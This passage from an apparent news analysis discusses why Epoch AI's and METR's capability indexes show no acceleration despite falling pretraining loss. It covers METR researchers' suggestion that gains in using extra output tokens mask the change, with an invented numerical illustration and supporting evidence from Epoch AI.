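If a lower loss makes models more capable, test scores should also have started to rise faster in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows such a change. In a note of 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason, which Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example in long reasoning. Getting better at this can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes, and both indexes let models use as many tokens as are useful.

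Suppose a score rises by one point for every 0.01 fall in loss and by six points each time the number of tokens a model can use well doubles (these numbers are invented). The score would rise 12 points in a year with two doublings and no change in loss, and another 12 the next year if loss fell by 0.12 with no doublings. The score would rise in a straight line over the two years, even though the loss curve would bend sharply between them.

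METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports. On its own, the explanation seems to need a coincidence, since one kind of progress must slow just as the other speeds up. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 gives a reason this might happen. A lab has limited compute and staff, so when it moves them from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, progress in reinforcement learning would tend to slow and progress in pretraining would tend to speed up.

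Evidence from an earlier period gives the idea some support. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated when developers began to use more reinforcement learning, long reasoning and more compute per answer, all within a few months. An index based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's own explanation is that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. If METR's suggestion is right, tests that leave little room for long reasoning should now show the break that the broader indexes lack, because a model taking them has to rely more on what it learned in pretraining.
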